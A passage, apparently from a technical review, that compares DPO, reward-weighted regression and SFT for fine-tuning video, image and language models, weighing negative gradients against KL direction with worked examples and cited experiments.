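They also ran a second round for the models trained on Gemini's verdicts, using newly generated videos. Over the training and test prompts combined, Gemini's acceptance rate for RWR rose from 52.66% to 56.41% in the first round and to 58.83% in the second. From the same starting point, DPO's rose to 56.17% and then to 56.25%. Out of 1,280 videos, the second round added 31 acceptances for RWR and one for DPO. Even on the generous assumption that the videos are independent, RWR's gain is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it is no firmer than DPO's lead on the test prompts. Three quarters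 of these videos come from training prompts, so the combined figures also cannot show whether the extra round helped RWR to generalise.

Furuta and colleagues suggest that DPO stalled because the new videos had become similarly good, making it hard to judge which of two was better. This explanation would hold only if the labels had become less reliable, because a shortage of usable pairs seems unlikely to be the reason. About half of all random pairs contain one accepted and one rejected video at 53% acceptance, and the proportion is almost the same at 56%.

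In line with both results, they recommend DPO for a single fixed dataset or for optimising an automatic metric, and RWR when there is a budget for several rounds or when only a known set of prompts matters. Recommending DPO for automatic metrics is a little surprising, given what happened with HPSv2.

### Two explanations for one comparison

Furuta and colleagues offer their two explanations in different places. In discussing how well each model optimised its own reward, they count DPO ahead of RWR on seven of ten measures and take this to imply that choices "such as a direction of KL-regularization" matter. (The printed figures put DPO ahead on six, with one PickScore comparison decided by the fourth decimal place.) In discussing the acceptance rates, they "guess the lack of negative gradients" might explain why RWR and SFT generalise less well, and cite Tajwar and colleagues. They are more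 definite in their advice on choosing an algorithm, where they say that DPO improves the metrics more because it has a negative gradient.

The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because moving from RWR to DPO changed several things at once. DPO lowers the probability of rejected videos, uses a different form of loss, and ties the model more directly to its starting point, since only DPO's loss contains the reference model. The experiment did not test DPO without lowering the probability of rejected videos, or RWR with an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model.

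A less prominent result suggests that this third difference matters. Furuta and colleagues ran the models on about 8,500 other captions from the same dataset and measured the Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos. Lower is better. The pre-trained model scored 10.78, DPO 11.98, RWR 13.63 and SFT 14.13. A similar measure for single frames gave 4.27, 4.30, 4.96 and 5.12, in the same order.

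DPO therefore damaged the model's existing abilities least, while RWR damaged them nearly as much as SFT did. A model that stays closer to its starting point has less opportunity to get worse on prompts outside its training set. This could account for much of DPO's advantage on the test prompts, even if lowering the probability of bad videos contributed nothing. But people also rated DPO ten points above the pre-trained model on those prompts. Staying close to that model could not easily explain this improvement, so something in DPO's training signal did carry over to new prompts.

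### Comparisons in other image and video models

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that RWR did clearly worse than a policy-gradient method, DDPO, in image generation, even though RWR had several rounds of fresh samples. The rewards included image file size, predicted aesthetic quality and agreement with the prompt. A policy gradient scales the update for each sample by its reward, so a sample with a negative reward becomes less likely. DDPO treats the removal of noise as a series of small decisions and can calculate the probability of each one exactly.

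Black and colleagues point to RWR's reliance on an approximate likelihood for the whole image, which in their view means it optimises the reward "only very approximately". This explanation, which involves neither negative gradients nor KL direction, may well account for DDPO's lead over RWR. It explains DPO's lead less well, because DPO uses the same kind of approximation.

Soon after Furuta and colleagues' experiment, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger video comparison in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. They collected preferences between pairs of videos from 12 generators, trained a reward model on those preferences and used it to relabel the training data. They then compared three ways of fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter video model: SFT on the preferred videos, RWR and DPO. Their RWR used exponential weights, as in the standard derivation.

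The tuned model is a flow model, a relative of diffusion models that learns the direction (or velocity) leading from an image or video to pure noise and generates by following that direction backwards. For each method, the first three columns below show how often the reward model scored the tuned model's video higher than the pre-trained model's on a separate set of prompts, so 50% means no change. The last column is the total score on VBench, a benchmark that does not use the reward model.

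| Method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match with prompt | VBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 50.00% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 83.19 |
| SFT | 61.27% | 76.13% | 46.35% | 82.31 |
| RWR | 59.05% | 69.70% | 48.35% | 82.27 |
| DPO, β varying with noise | 88.44% | 91.23% | 28.14% | 80.90 |
| DPO, constant β | 90.95% | 81.01% | 68.26% | 83.41 |

DPO with a constant β beat RWR by wide margins here, and RWR again looked much like SFT. However, RWR scored higher than DPO on motion quality in a harder set of prompts, 78.87% to 71.43%. The same reward model labelled the training data and judged the results, which favours whichever method follows its preferences most closely. On VBench, DPO and RWR differ by only about one point. Human raters compared the DPO model with the pre-trained model, not with RWR.

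Both DPO versions in the table push down the worse video in each pair, but they set β differently. In the first, β shrinks as noise increases, which is what a direct derivation gives for this kind of model. In the second, Liu and colleagues held β constant, which raised the match with the prompt from 28% to 68%. That gain is twice the gap between RWR and the better DPO version. So a negative gradient doesn't guarantee an advantage over RWR, and the setting that controls distance from the reference can matter more than the choice between the two methods. Even with a constant β, too much DPO training seriously harmed video quality, and the researchers limited the damage by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

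The training data also made this a hard test for RWR. Its derivation assumes samples from the reference model, but these videos came from a collection of other generators, some of them older. RWR learns to imitate the videos it is given, including their general look, whereas much of what two videos have in common cancels out in a DPO pair. RWR on outside data makes more sense when the data are better than the model's own output. *AesRM* (2026) uses it this way on Wan2.2, a more recent video model, weighting each high-quality example video by how it compares with the model's own attempt.

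None of these experiments removes the negative term and leaves everything else alone. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, come closest. Their method trains an image model in repeated rounds on its own samples. It rescales the rewards for each prompt to lie between 0 and 1, with the average image at about 0.5. In one of the settings they use, the loss for an image with rescaled reward r is

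r · ‖v_new − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖(2 · v_old − v_new) − v‖²

Here v is the true velocity for that image, and v_old and v_new are the predictions of the old model and the new model being trained. The first term is RWR with the reward as the weight. The second term reflects the new prediction through the old one, so lowering this term moves the new model away from bad images. When Zheng and colleagues left out the second term, the rewards collapsed "almost instantly".

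The cause of this dramatic effect may not be the apparent one. At the start of a round, when the new model equals the old one, the full loss pulls the model towards each image with strength 2r − 1, so it moves the model towards good images and away from bad ones, and average images have no effect. Without the second term the strength is r, and the model moves towards nearly everything it has generated. If the old model predicted the velocities of its own samples perfectly, the two versions would on average push in the same direction. In practice its samples contain small errors, especially with the ten generation steps used in these tests. The full loss largely cancels errors that good and bad images share, whereas RWR copies them, and they can build up over repeated training.

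On this account, the second term helps mainly by stopping the model from imitating its own average output. It is also the only part of the loss that contains the old model, so removing it removes an anchor to that model. The collapse was in rewards during training, so it does not show how the term affects results on held-out prompts. RWR improved over two rounds in Furuta and colleagues' experiment, so positive-only training on a model's own samples does not always lead to collapse. Zheng and colleagues note that language models behave differently, and that training them on accepted samples alone remains a strong baseline.

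## The case for negative gradients

Positive-only training suppresses bad responses only as a side effect. The case for negative gradients is that this effect is weak or even reversed in a real model, because good and bad responses to the same prompt have much in common. Two answers to a maths question use the same language and notation, and often share most of their steps. Training on the good answer makes these shared parts more likely, which can make the bad answer more likely too. A loss that raises the probability of the good answer and lowers that of the bad one cancels its effect on the shared parts and acts on the differences.

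### Shared features in a small example

Suppose a model describes each response y by a list of features φ(y) and has one adjustable weight per feature. A response's score, or logit, is the weighted sum of its features, and exponentiating and normalising the scores gives the probabilities. For such a model

∇log π(y) = φ(y) − average of φ over the model's responses

Take a winner with features (1, 1), a loser with (1, 0) and a third response with (0, 0), and let their probabilities be 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The average features are (0.7, 0.1), so the gradient is (0.3, 0.9) for the winner and (0.3, −0.1) for the loser. A positive-only step moves the weights along the winner's gradient. A contrastive step moves them along the winner's gradient minus the loser's, which is (0, 1), so the weight of the shared feature does not change. To first order, these steps change the log-probabilities as follows,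 per unit of learning rate:

| Response | Features | Probability | Positive-only step | Contrastive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | (1, 1) | 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Loser | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Third response | (0, 0) | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Both steps raise the winner's probability by the same amount. The positive-only step takes all of that increase from the third response, which may be harmless, and leaves the loser's probability unchanged. If each response had its own score, the same kind of step would have lowered the loser's log-probability by 0.24, but here the shared feature prevents that decrease entirely.

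The positive-only step can also raise the loser. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the shared feature is less common to begin with, and the positive-only step raises the loser by 0.4, whereas the contrastive step still lowers it by 0.1.

These figures describe a single small step. In the first version the loser's probability starts to fall from the next step, and with enough training on this one prompt either method would make the winner almost certain. The argument therefore matters most when training stops early or when many prompts share the same weights. Unlike the contrastive step, the positive-only step adds 0.3 to the weight of the shared feature, which on any other prompt favours every response with that feature, good or bad.

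### Experiments on fixed data

Tajwar and colleagues compared losses with and without a negative gradient on a range of tasks. They also ran on-policy versions, but the offline runs are better evidence about the loss itself because the methods learn from the same fixed responses.

Their simplest task is a bandit, a problem in which the model makes one choice and gets an immediate reward. The prompt is one token, and the response is 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100. Each token has a reward, and the response's reward is the average of its tokens' rewards. In one version the reward peaks at token 70, which the reference model rarely produces, and in the other it peaks at token 20, which is close to the reference model's usual output. The model is a transformer (the standard language-model architecture) with only 0.9 million parameters.

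Tajwar and colleagues trained it in four ways. Best-of-N samples several responses to each prompt, ten in this case, and raises the likelihood of the best one. RWR uses exponential weights. IPO is a relative of DPO that also compares pairs but aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios. The remaining method is best-of-N with an added term that pushes down the other nine responses:

loss = −log π(y_best|x) + λ · sum over the other nine of log π(y|x)

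They usually set λ to 1. This loss can fall without limit, so they stopped pushing down any response whose probability was already below a threshold.

IPO and best-of-N with the push-down both learned better policies than plain best-of-N and RWR. Adding the push-down to best-of-N improved it significantly under both rewards and, in the researchers' words, "closes the performance gap to IPO". (A later passage in the same paper describes it as still behind the contrastive method.)

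This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of negative gradients. The two versions of best-of-N use the same sampled responses and the same network, and neither loss contains a reference model or DPO's logistic function. The improvement therefore cannot come from DPO's tie to the reference model or its weighting of pairs.

The test is still imperfect, because the added term also raises the number of responses that contribute to the gradient from one to ten. RWR does not control for this well, even though it can give positive weight to every response. Tajwar and colleagues usually set its β to 0.1, with rewards rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. A difference of half a standard deviation in reward then changes the weight by a factor of about 150, so RWR also learned mostly from a few of the best samples. The methods that push down the probability of some responses also moved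 further from the reference model, which may account for part of their higher reward. However, when the reward peaked at the rare token, IPO also had the better trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

The next three tasks use a language model and a reward that depends only on the length of its response:

- In Min Length, shorter responses are better.
- In Mode Length, the best length is 203 tokens, the average in the dataset.
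- In Skew Length, shorter is again better, but the researchers cut 95% of the training responses to short random lengths, so the data look unlike the reference model's own output.

DPO beat both offline RWR and SFT (trained on the preferred responses) in Min Length and Skew Length. It brought the average length down to 1 token in Min Length and about 12 tokens in Skew Length. In Mode Length, all three methods did about equally well.

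Tajwar and colleagues then tested more realistic preferences. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of instructions, they trained Pythia-1.4B on pairs of its own responses, ranked by a reward model in place of human judges. On UltraFeedback, a larger dataset, they trained Mistral-7B on responses from stronger models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On both datasets, DPO improved on the reference model by much more than SFT on the preferred responses did. These results are weaker evidence about the sign than the bandit results, because DPO differs from SFT in several other ways and the researchers list 20 combinations of settings for DPO but only four for SFT.

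On held-out pairs from both datasets, SFT on the preferred responses raised the likelihood of both the preferred and the dispreferred responses, as the shared-feature argument predicts, and the gap between them hardly grew. DPO widened the gap in both cases, although with Pythia the preferred response also became less likely.

*ORPO* (2024) provides a closer comparison. Its method adds a term to SFT that rewards the model for favouring the preferred response over the dispreferred one, and it needs no reference model. With this term, the likelihood of the dispreferred response fell during training, while that of the preferred response stayed close to its level under SFT alone. The first small example shows the same pattern.

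In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), training on rejected responses helped only when the loss also penalised them. As a control, the paper used SFT to raise the likelihood of both the chosen and the rejected responses in UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a standard model, this did slightly worse than SFT on the chosen responses alone. When Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B were trained with either version of SFT, they won less than 3% of comparisons. With DPO they won between 4.7% and 16.8%, depending on the model and the scoring method.

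*Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) tests the negative term in a different setting, where a model learns from a teacher's token probabilities. The full method pulls the model towards the teacher at some positions in the text and pushes it away at others. Removing the push lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on all four search benchmarks, by 1.4% to 4.0%. The positions where the model had been pushed away then contributed nothing to training, so the ablation removed some training signal as well as the negative sign.

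### Why the advantage depends on how rare good responses are

Tajwar and colleagues found little or no benefit from negative gradients when the reference model already gave high-reward responses often, most clearly in the Mode Length task. When the reward in the bandit task peaked near the tokens the reference model usually produced, the gap between RWR and IPO was smaller, and best-of-N beat IPO in a simpler version with one-token responses.

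The reweighting in their Lemma 6.3 helps explain this pattern. When each training example is the better of two samples, even a response that wins every comparison appears at most twice as often in the training data as among the samples. A model that fits these data exactly can therefore at most double the probability of any response. For best-of-ten, the limit is a factor of ten.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the best response, C, has a reference probability of 5%. If a judge always picks the better of two samples, C makes up 9.75% of the winners, so SFT that fits the winners perfectly would raise C's probability to 9.75% and no further. DPO has no such limit when the labels are consistent. RWR with steep exponential weights can also exceed this limit, but it then depends on a handful of samples. Doubling the probability of a very short response helps little if the reference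 model almost never writes one, but doubling may be enough if good responses are already common.

This limit does not explain DPO's lead in the text-to-video experiment of Furuta and colleagues, because good videos were not too rare to imitate. Gemini accepted about half of the pre-trained model's videos, and a model that perfectly fitted those would produce only acceptable videos. If negative gradients helped there, they probably did so by cancelling shared features.

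### What Lemma 6.2 guarantees

Tajwar and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Write g⁺ for ∇log π of the preferred response and g⁻ for that of the dispreferred one, and consider updates of the form

new parameters = old parameters + η · average of [ c₁ · g⁺ − c₂ · g⁻ ]

Here η is the learning rate, and c₁ and c₂ are non-negative numbers that may depend on the pair. DPO has c₁ = c₂, while weighted imitation has c₂ = 0. Lemma 6.2 makes two claims:

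- For any model and any training step, some dataset of pairs exists for which c₂ > 0 gives a gap between the two log-likelihoods at least as large as c₂ = 0 does.
- If the average of g⁺ · g⁻ is also zero or negative throughout training (the gradient-alignment condition), then c₂ > 0 makes the preferred response at least as likely, and the dispreferred one at most as likely, as c₂ = 0 would.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for one small step on one pair. Adding the push-down changes the result of that step by these amounts:

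log-likelihood of y⁺: −η · c₂ · (g⁺ · g⁻)

log-likelihood of y⁻: −η · c₂ · ‖g⁻‖²

gap between them: η · c₂ · (‖g⁻‖² − g⁺ · g⁻)

If the dispreferred response is a random sample from the current model, g⁻ averages to zero, and so does g⁺ · g⁻. With a constant c₂, the change in the gap is therefore positive on average, so at least one suitable dispreferred response must exist. The published proof prints c₁ in place of one c₂ in the formula for the gap, but correcting this doesn't change the conclusion.

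The lemma is a fairly weak guarantee, since it does not show that an ordinary preference dataset is suitable. Its gradient-alignment condition also conflicts somewhat with the shared-feature argument. Imitating the preferred response makes the dispreferred one more likely exactly when g⁺ · g⁻ is positive. Negative gradients should solve this problem, but the condition fails in this case.

In the small example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give a product of 0.4. The positive-only step raises the winner by 1.3, while the contrastive step raises it by only 0.9 but widens the gap slightly more. The product was probably also positive in Tajwar and colleagues' language-model experiments, since SFT raised both likelihoods there. In such cases, one can expect adding the negative gradient to widen the gap but not to raise the winner further.

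Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured the two halves of DPO's gradient separately. At each stage of training, they estimated whether each half was moving the model towards the responses it would give after training. On new prompts of the same kind as the training data, most of this movement came from the positive half. On prompts from a different dataset, the negative half became the main contributor late in training. These measurements do not show whether the final responses were better.

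### Learning from pairs of weak responses

Perhaps the most striking evidence for contrast comes from data too poor to imitate. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that two weak responses can improve a stronger model if one is better than the other.

A short calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones come independently from π_l. Minimising the DPO loss then amounts to training a classifier to tell which response came from which source. The best implicit reward is log(π_w/π_l) plus a constant, so the ideal model is

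π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

SFT on the chosen responses would replace the model with π_w. DPO keeps the reference model and multiplies it by a ratio in which anything equally common in the chosen and rejected sources cancels. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the chosen source 50% and the rejected source 25%. Ideally, SFT would bring the model down to 50%, while DPO with β = 1 would bring it up to 82%.

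*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues instead that the quality of the chosen responses matters most and that the quality of the rejected ones may not be essential. It points out that when β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, DPO's ideal result is π_w, which follows from the formula above. In this special case, pushing down the rejected responses gains nothing over ideal SFT. With a smaller β or a weaker source of rejected responses, DPO can in principle go well beyond the chosen data.

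Geng and colleagues tested the idea by removing from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. They also paired the responses of Llama 3.1 8B with those of its smaller sibling and trained the larger model to prefer its own. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks:

| Model | Chosen and rejected responses | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
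| Llama 3.2 3B | Filtered UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Filtered UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own over Llama 3.2 3B's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

In every case, SFT lowered the score and DPO raised it slightly. DPO's regularisation towards the reference model could explain why it did less damage than SFT, but keeping a model close to its starting point cannot by itself improve it. When Geng and colleagues reversed the pairs in the last row, so that the model learned to prefer its sibling's responses, the score fell to 63.2. The result therefore depended on which response was preferred, though these differences are small.

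A simpler experiment gave a much larger effect. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response on held-out prompts. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, while using three headings in both responses left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned to use more headings from examples that contained fewer than it already used, but it had not learned a sensible limit.

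Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, to prefer the responses of Qwen 2.5 3B to those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0. Qwen 2.5 3B is about as good as the model being trained, but even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B versions raised the average to 59.3, although the 1.5B model scores only 45.8.

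They then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the difference in quality grew to about half a point on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the model worse. They preferred the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B model and the 14B model. In these pairings, the chosen and rejected responses were much better than anything the trained model could write, and training lowered the likelihood of both kinds of response.

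Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier. A student is trained to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's. The student's own prediction cancels out of the gradient, so only examples where the teachers disagree contribute to it. On average, the update points along the difference between the two teachers' parameter vectors, after these are scaled to equal length. Training improves the student, even one that is already better than both teachers, as long as the teachers' errors do not reinforce its own too strongly and training stops in time.

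How much it helps depends on what the teachers have in common. For a student with 79.5% accuracy and teachers with 70.5% and 63.1%, the best possible stopping point gets the student only to 79.6% if all three make unrelated errors. If the two teachers err in the same direction, most of their error cancels and the student can reach about 86%. This is another instance of the shared-feature argument, and it suggests that two models from the same family may make a better pair of teachers than two unrelated ones.

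DPO can improve a model using the same kind of responses that make it worse under SFT. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, reports that further SFT on reasoning by Qwen3 32B made the Olmo 3 reasoning model worse. DPO that preferred the same kind of responses to much poorer ones from Qwen3 0.6B, on 200,000 prompts, then improved the model on a wide range of benchmarks. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast for Nemotron-8B trained on maths problems. SFT on responses from a weaker model, s1-7B, lowered its scores, while DPO that preferred those responses to s1-3B's raised them.

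### When the difference is not quality

Subtraction removes what two responses share and keeps everything else, including differences that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why this is a particular problem when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. If a stylistic feature appears in a share p of the chosen responses and q of the rejected ones, a classifier that looks only at that feature picks the chosen response with probability

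1/2 + |p − q| / 2

If one model writes all the preferred responses and uses bullet points in 80% of them, and another writes all the rejected responses and uses them in 30%, bullet points alone can identify the preferred response in 75% of pairs, with a random guess when both or neither response has them. More data from the same two models will not reduce this figure. DPO can then lower its loss by learning the preferred model's style.

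In their experiments it seems to have done so. They trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on preference data from many models, ranked by a judge, and its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When the responses to the same prompts came from a single pair of models, the score fell by 0.14 points on average. Yet across their experiments, models trained with DPO learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more accurately with single pairs. Drawing the responses from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average result for three of the four models they tested, but not to the level of the judged data. They did not alter the stylistic features directly, so the evidence that style caused the failure is indirect. It is also hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' success on a larger OLMo 2 model, where training on responses from one pair of Qwen models matched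 the results from the original preference data.

A rejected response can also have too little in common with the chosen one. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) reports results from training models on medical questions, with random wrong options as the rejected answers. DPO scored 8 points below SFT with Phi-3-mini and 14 below with Qwen2.5-7B. It outperformed SFT only with Llama-3.2-3B, the model with the least knowledge of the subject, by 7 points. The paper's explanation is that an arbitrary wrong answer provides little training signal if the model would not have given it anyway, and that a wrong answer closer to the correct one would be more informative.

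Lee and colleagues' most awkward result for this line of argument is that training Nemotron-8B to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones still improved its maths score. They took one model's solutions to the same 3,500 maths problems and built four sets of preference pairs, covering every combination of correct and incorrect answers. Training on any of the four sets raised the score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, and preferring correct to incorrect solutions worked best.

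Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. They may be right, but DPO on this kind of data might instead help the model somewhat whichever response it pushes down. They do not report a control with randomly ordered pairs, which could have separated the two explanations. On science questions, the two sets with incorrect rejected solutions did slightly better than the two with correct ones, at about 57.2% against 56.7%. The case for negative gradients predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is only half a point.

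## The case for KL direction

Furuta and colleagues also suggested that the direction of KL regularisation might explain DPO's advantage. Since RWR and DPO share an ideal policy, the direction can matter only by affecting how quickly each method fits that policy or what errors it leaves. Reversing the KL penalty is a separate change because it alters the ideal policy itself, as *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) points out.

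### Why the fit could matter on new prompts

When a model cannot match its target, a mode-covering forward-KL fit may produce poor responses that lie between the good ones, as well as the good ones themselves, while a mode-seeking reverse-KL fit may miss some good responses. Ji and colleagues argue that missing some is the better error, because variety is worth having only among good responses.

The usual illustration of KL direction has a target with two peaks and a model with only one. In a discussion of forgetting in *Lecture 10*, Lambert objects that language models can have many peaks, so intuitions from this picture may mislead. But shared parameters can also prevent a model from matching the target exactly, and this version of the argument applies directly to held-out prompts.

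Suppose a model cannot tell two prompts apart and has to answer both from the same distribution. One response suits only the first prompt, another suits only the second, and a third is passable for both:

| Response | Target, prompt 1 | Target, prompt 2 | Forward-KL fit | Reverse-KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits prompt 1 only | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.305 | 0.14 |
| Suits prompt 2 only | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.305 | 0.14 |
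| Passable for both | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.72 |

Minimising the total forward KL gives the average of the two targets, while minimising the total reverse KL gives their geometric mean (the square root of their product), rescaled to sum to one. On either prompt, the forward-KL fit gives the wrong answer 30.5% of the time and the reverse-KL fit 14%. Unfamiliar prompts may often put a model in this position, where it cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt and the safe response is the better choice. This seems to be the strongest reason to expect KL direction to affect generalisation, provided that the methods actually make these fits.

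### What Lemma 6.1 covers

Tajwar and colleagues use KL direction to group on-policy sampling and negative gradients together as "mode-seeking" objectives. They state in Lemma 6.1 that on-policy reinforcement learning and on-policy weighted likelihood both minimise a reverse KL to the optimal policy.

For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, this follows from the formula for J(π) derived earlier. Lambert stresses that it holds only when the penalty is used. Several recent training recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no penalty for diverging from a reference model, so they have no such tilted target to fit.

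For on-policy RWR the lemma is doubtful. The proof states that weighted likelihood on fresh samples minimises the same loss as reinforcement learning, but does not derive this. If the model draws new samples after every step, the average RWR update is

average over y from π of exp(r(x, y)/β) · ∇log π(y|x)

This is the gradient of the average of exp(r/β) under the model. Following it to convergence would put all the probability on the highest-reward response rather than produce the tilted target. If training instead takes many steps on each batch, then by Lemma 6.3 each round is a forward-KL fit to a tilted version of the model that produced the batch. Neither procedure is a reverse-KL fit to π\*, so using fresh samples does not make a method reverse-KL, even though reverse KL is an average over the model's own samples.

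### One step of each fit

Lemma 6.4 compares the two fits in the simplest possible model, which has a separate adjustable score for every response. Let p(y) be the model's current probability for a response, q(y) its target probability and η the learning rate. One gradient step changes log p(y) by the following amounts, plus a constant that is the same for every response:

Forward KL: η · (q(y) − p(y))

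Reverse KL: η · p(y) · [ log(q(y)/p(y)) + KL(p || q) ]

The forward KL step for a response y depends on how far its probability p(y) is from the target. The reverse KL step depends on the relative error, through the logarithm, multiplied by p(y). The reverse step is therefore very small for a response that the model almost never gives, however much the target favours it.

These are the steps for the earlier three-response example, starting from the reference model and with η = 1:

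| Response | Reward | Model | Target | Forward step | Reverse step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.567 | −0.490 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | +0.100 | +0.325 |
| C | 1 | 0.05 | 0.52 | +0.467 | +0.165 |

Both steps move probability away from A. The forward step gives most of the increase to C, the best response. The reverse step favours B, which is middling but five times as common, so C at first falls further behind B. At the start of training, the bracket in the reverse formula equals the response's reward minus the average reward, divided by β. The first reverse-KL step is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient step, which raises responses in proportion to how common they are and how far their reward exceeds the average.

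### The three cases of Theorem 6.5

Theorem 6.5 takes two responses, y₁ and y₂, and compares how far one step of each fit moves the log-ratio log(p(y₁)/p(y₂)). It covers three situations, each for suitably chosen constants:

- **Case 1.** The model gives the two responses the same probability, bounded away from 0 and 1, and the target favours y₁ by at least a fixed margin. Reverse KL then moves the log-ratio further towards y₁ than forward KL does.
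- **Case 2.** The target gives them the same probability, which is larger than the model's probability for either by more than some constant factor. The model already favours y₁ by a fixed margin, but its probability for y₁ is bounded away from 1. Reverse KL then changes the log-ratio more in favour of y₁ than forward KL does.
- **Case 3.** The target again gives them the same probability, but this is smaller than the model's probability for either by some constant factor. The model favours y₁ as in case 2. Reverse KL then lowers y₁ relative to y₂ by more than forward KL does.

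Case 2 describes the commitment to some good responses. Let the model's probabilities be 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and the target's 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The forward step raises the two good responses by 0.25 and 0.35, which narrows the gap between them, while the reverse step raises them by 0.37 and 0.26, which widens it. In this example both fits would eventually reach the target, so the commitment is temporary. Tajwar and colleagues argue that it still matters because practitioners usually stop training early.

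Case 3 compares only the two bad responses with each other, so it doesn't show that the reverse step escapes bad responses faster. With model probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and target probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the reverse step cuts the more common bad response further, relative to the other bad response, than the forward step does. Yet the forward step raises the good response by 0.70, and the reverse step raises it by only 0.58. Only case 1 concerns how fast probability moves from a worse response to a better one.

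### Is reverse KL faster?

With just two responses the formulas become simple enough to test this. Write p and q for the model's and the target's probability of the good response. One step changes the log-ratio of good to bad by

Forward KL: 2η · (q − p)

Reverse KL: 2η · p · (1 − p) · [ log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p)) ]

For a target of (0.9, 0.1), the changes per unit of learning rate are:

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
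|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| (0.01, 0.99) | 1.78 | 0.13 |

Reverse KL is faster than forward KL from the even start, as case 1 predicts, but about 13 times slower when the good response is rare. The two speeds are equal when the good response has a probability of about 0.27. With very small steps from a probability of 0.01, forward KL reaches 0.5 in about a third of the time reverse KL takes.

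This is consistent with the theorem, whose conditions exclude the rare start. Case 1 requires equal model probabilities, and cases 2 and 3 require equal target probabilities. But equal model probabilities are not enough if both responses are rare. With model probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 and target probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the log-ratio of the first two responses changes by 0.40 under forward KL and by 0.08 under reverse KL. The lower bound on the model's probabilities in case 1 has to be high enough to exclude such examples.

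Comparing the fits at one learning rate is also somewhat artificial, since practitioners tune the rate for each method. But tuning cannot remove the dependence on p, because at any learning rate reverse KL makes slower progress on prompts where the good response is rare than on prompts where it is common.

The speed argument therefore fits poorly with the experiments it should explain. Tajwar and colleagues found that negative gradients helped most when high-reward responses were rare under the reference model, which is where a reverse-KL fit offers the least speed.

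Sampling is a more likely explanation. The forward step in Lemma 6.4 is an average over the target, which offline RWR approximates by reweighting samples from the reference model. In the rare case, the good response needs a weight of 90 and the bad one a weight of about 0.1. The weighted average is correct with infinitely many samples, but ten samples contain the good response less than 10% of the time. When they don't, RWR has only the bad response to imitate. A method can take the fast forward step only if its data include the rare response, and a fixed dataset may not include it.

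Ma, Nabati and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces*, compared forward and reverse KL in games. In each round, they multiplied the old policy by an exponential of how much better each action was than average, then trained a new policy to match the result using one of the two KL directions. In simulated 11-a-side football with 100 million steps of experience, the forward-KL policy won 68.5% of games and the reverse-KL policy won none. With a billion steps, the forward-KL policy won 98.1% and the reverse-KL policy won 99.4%. On ten Atari games, with equal training time, forward KL generally did better.

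This is evidence against a general speed advantage for reverse KL, but it doesn't show that forward KL is generally faster. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the low temperatures they used with forward KL, which sharpen the target, and to a clipping rule that slowed the reverse-KL updates. They also found that the forward-KL policies became deterministic more readily and sometimes collapsed, contrary to what the term "mode-covering" suggests. A very sharp target has only one mode to cover, so its sharpness can matter more than the KL direction.

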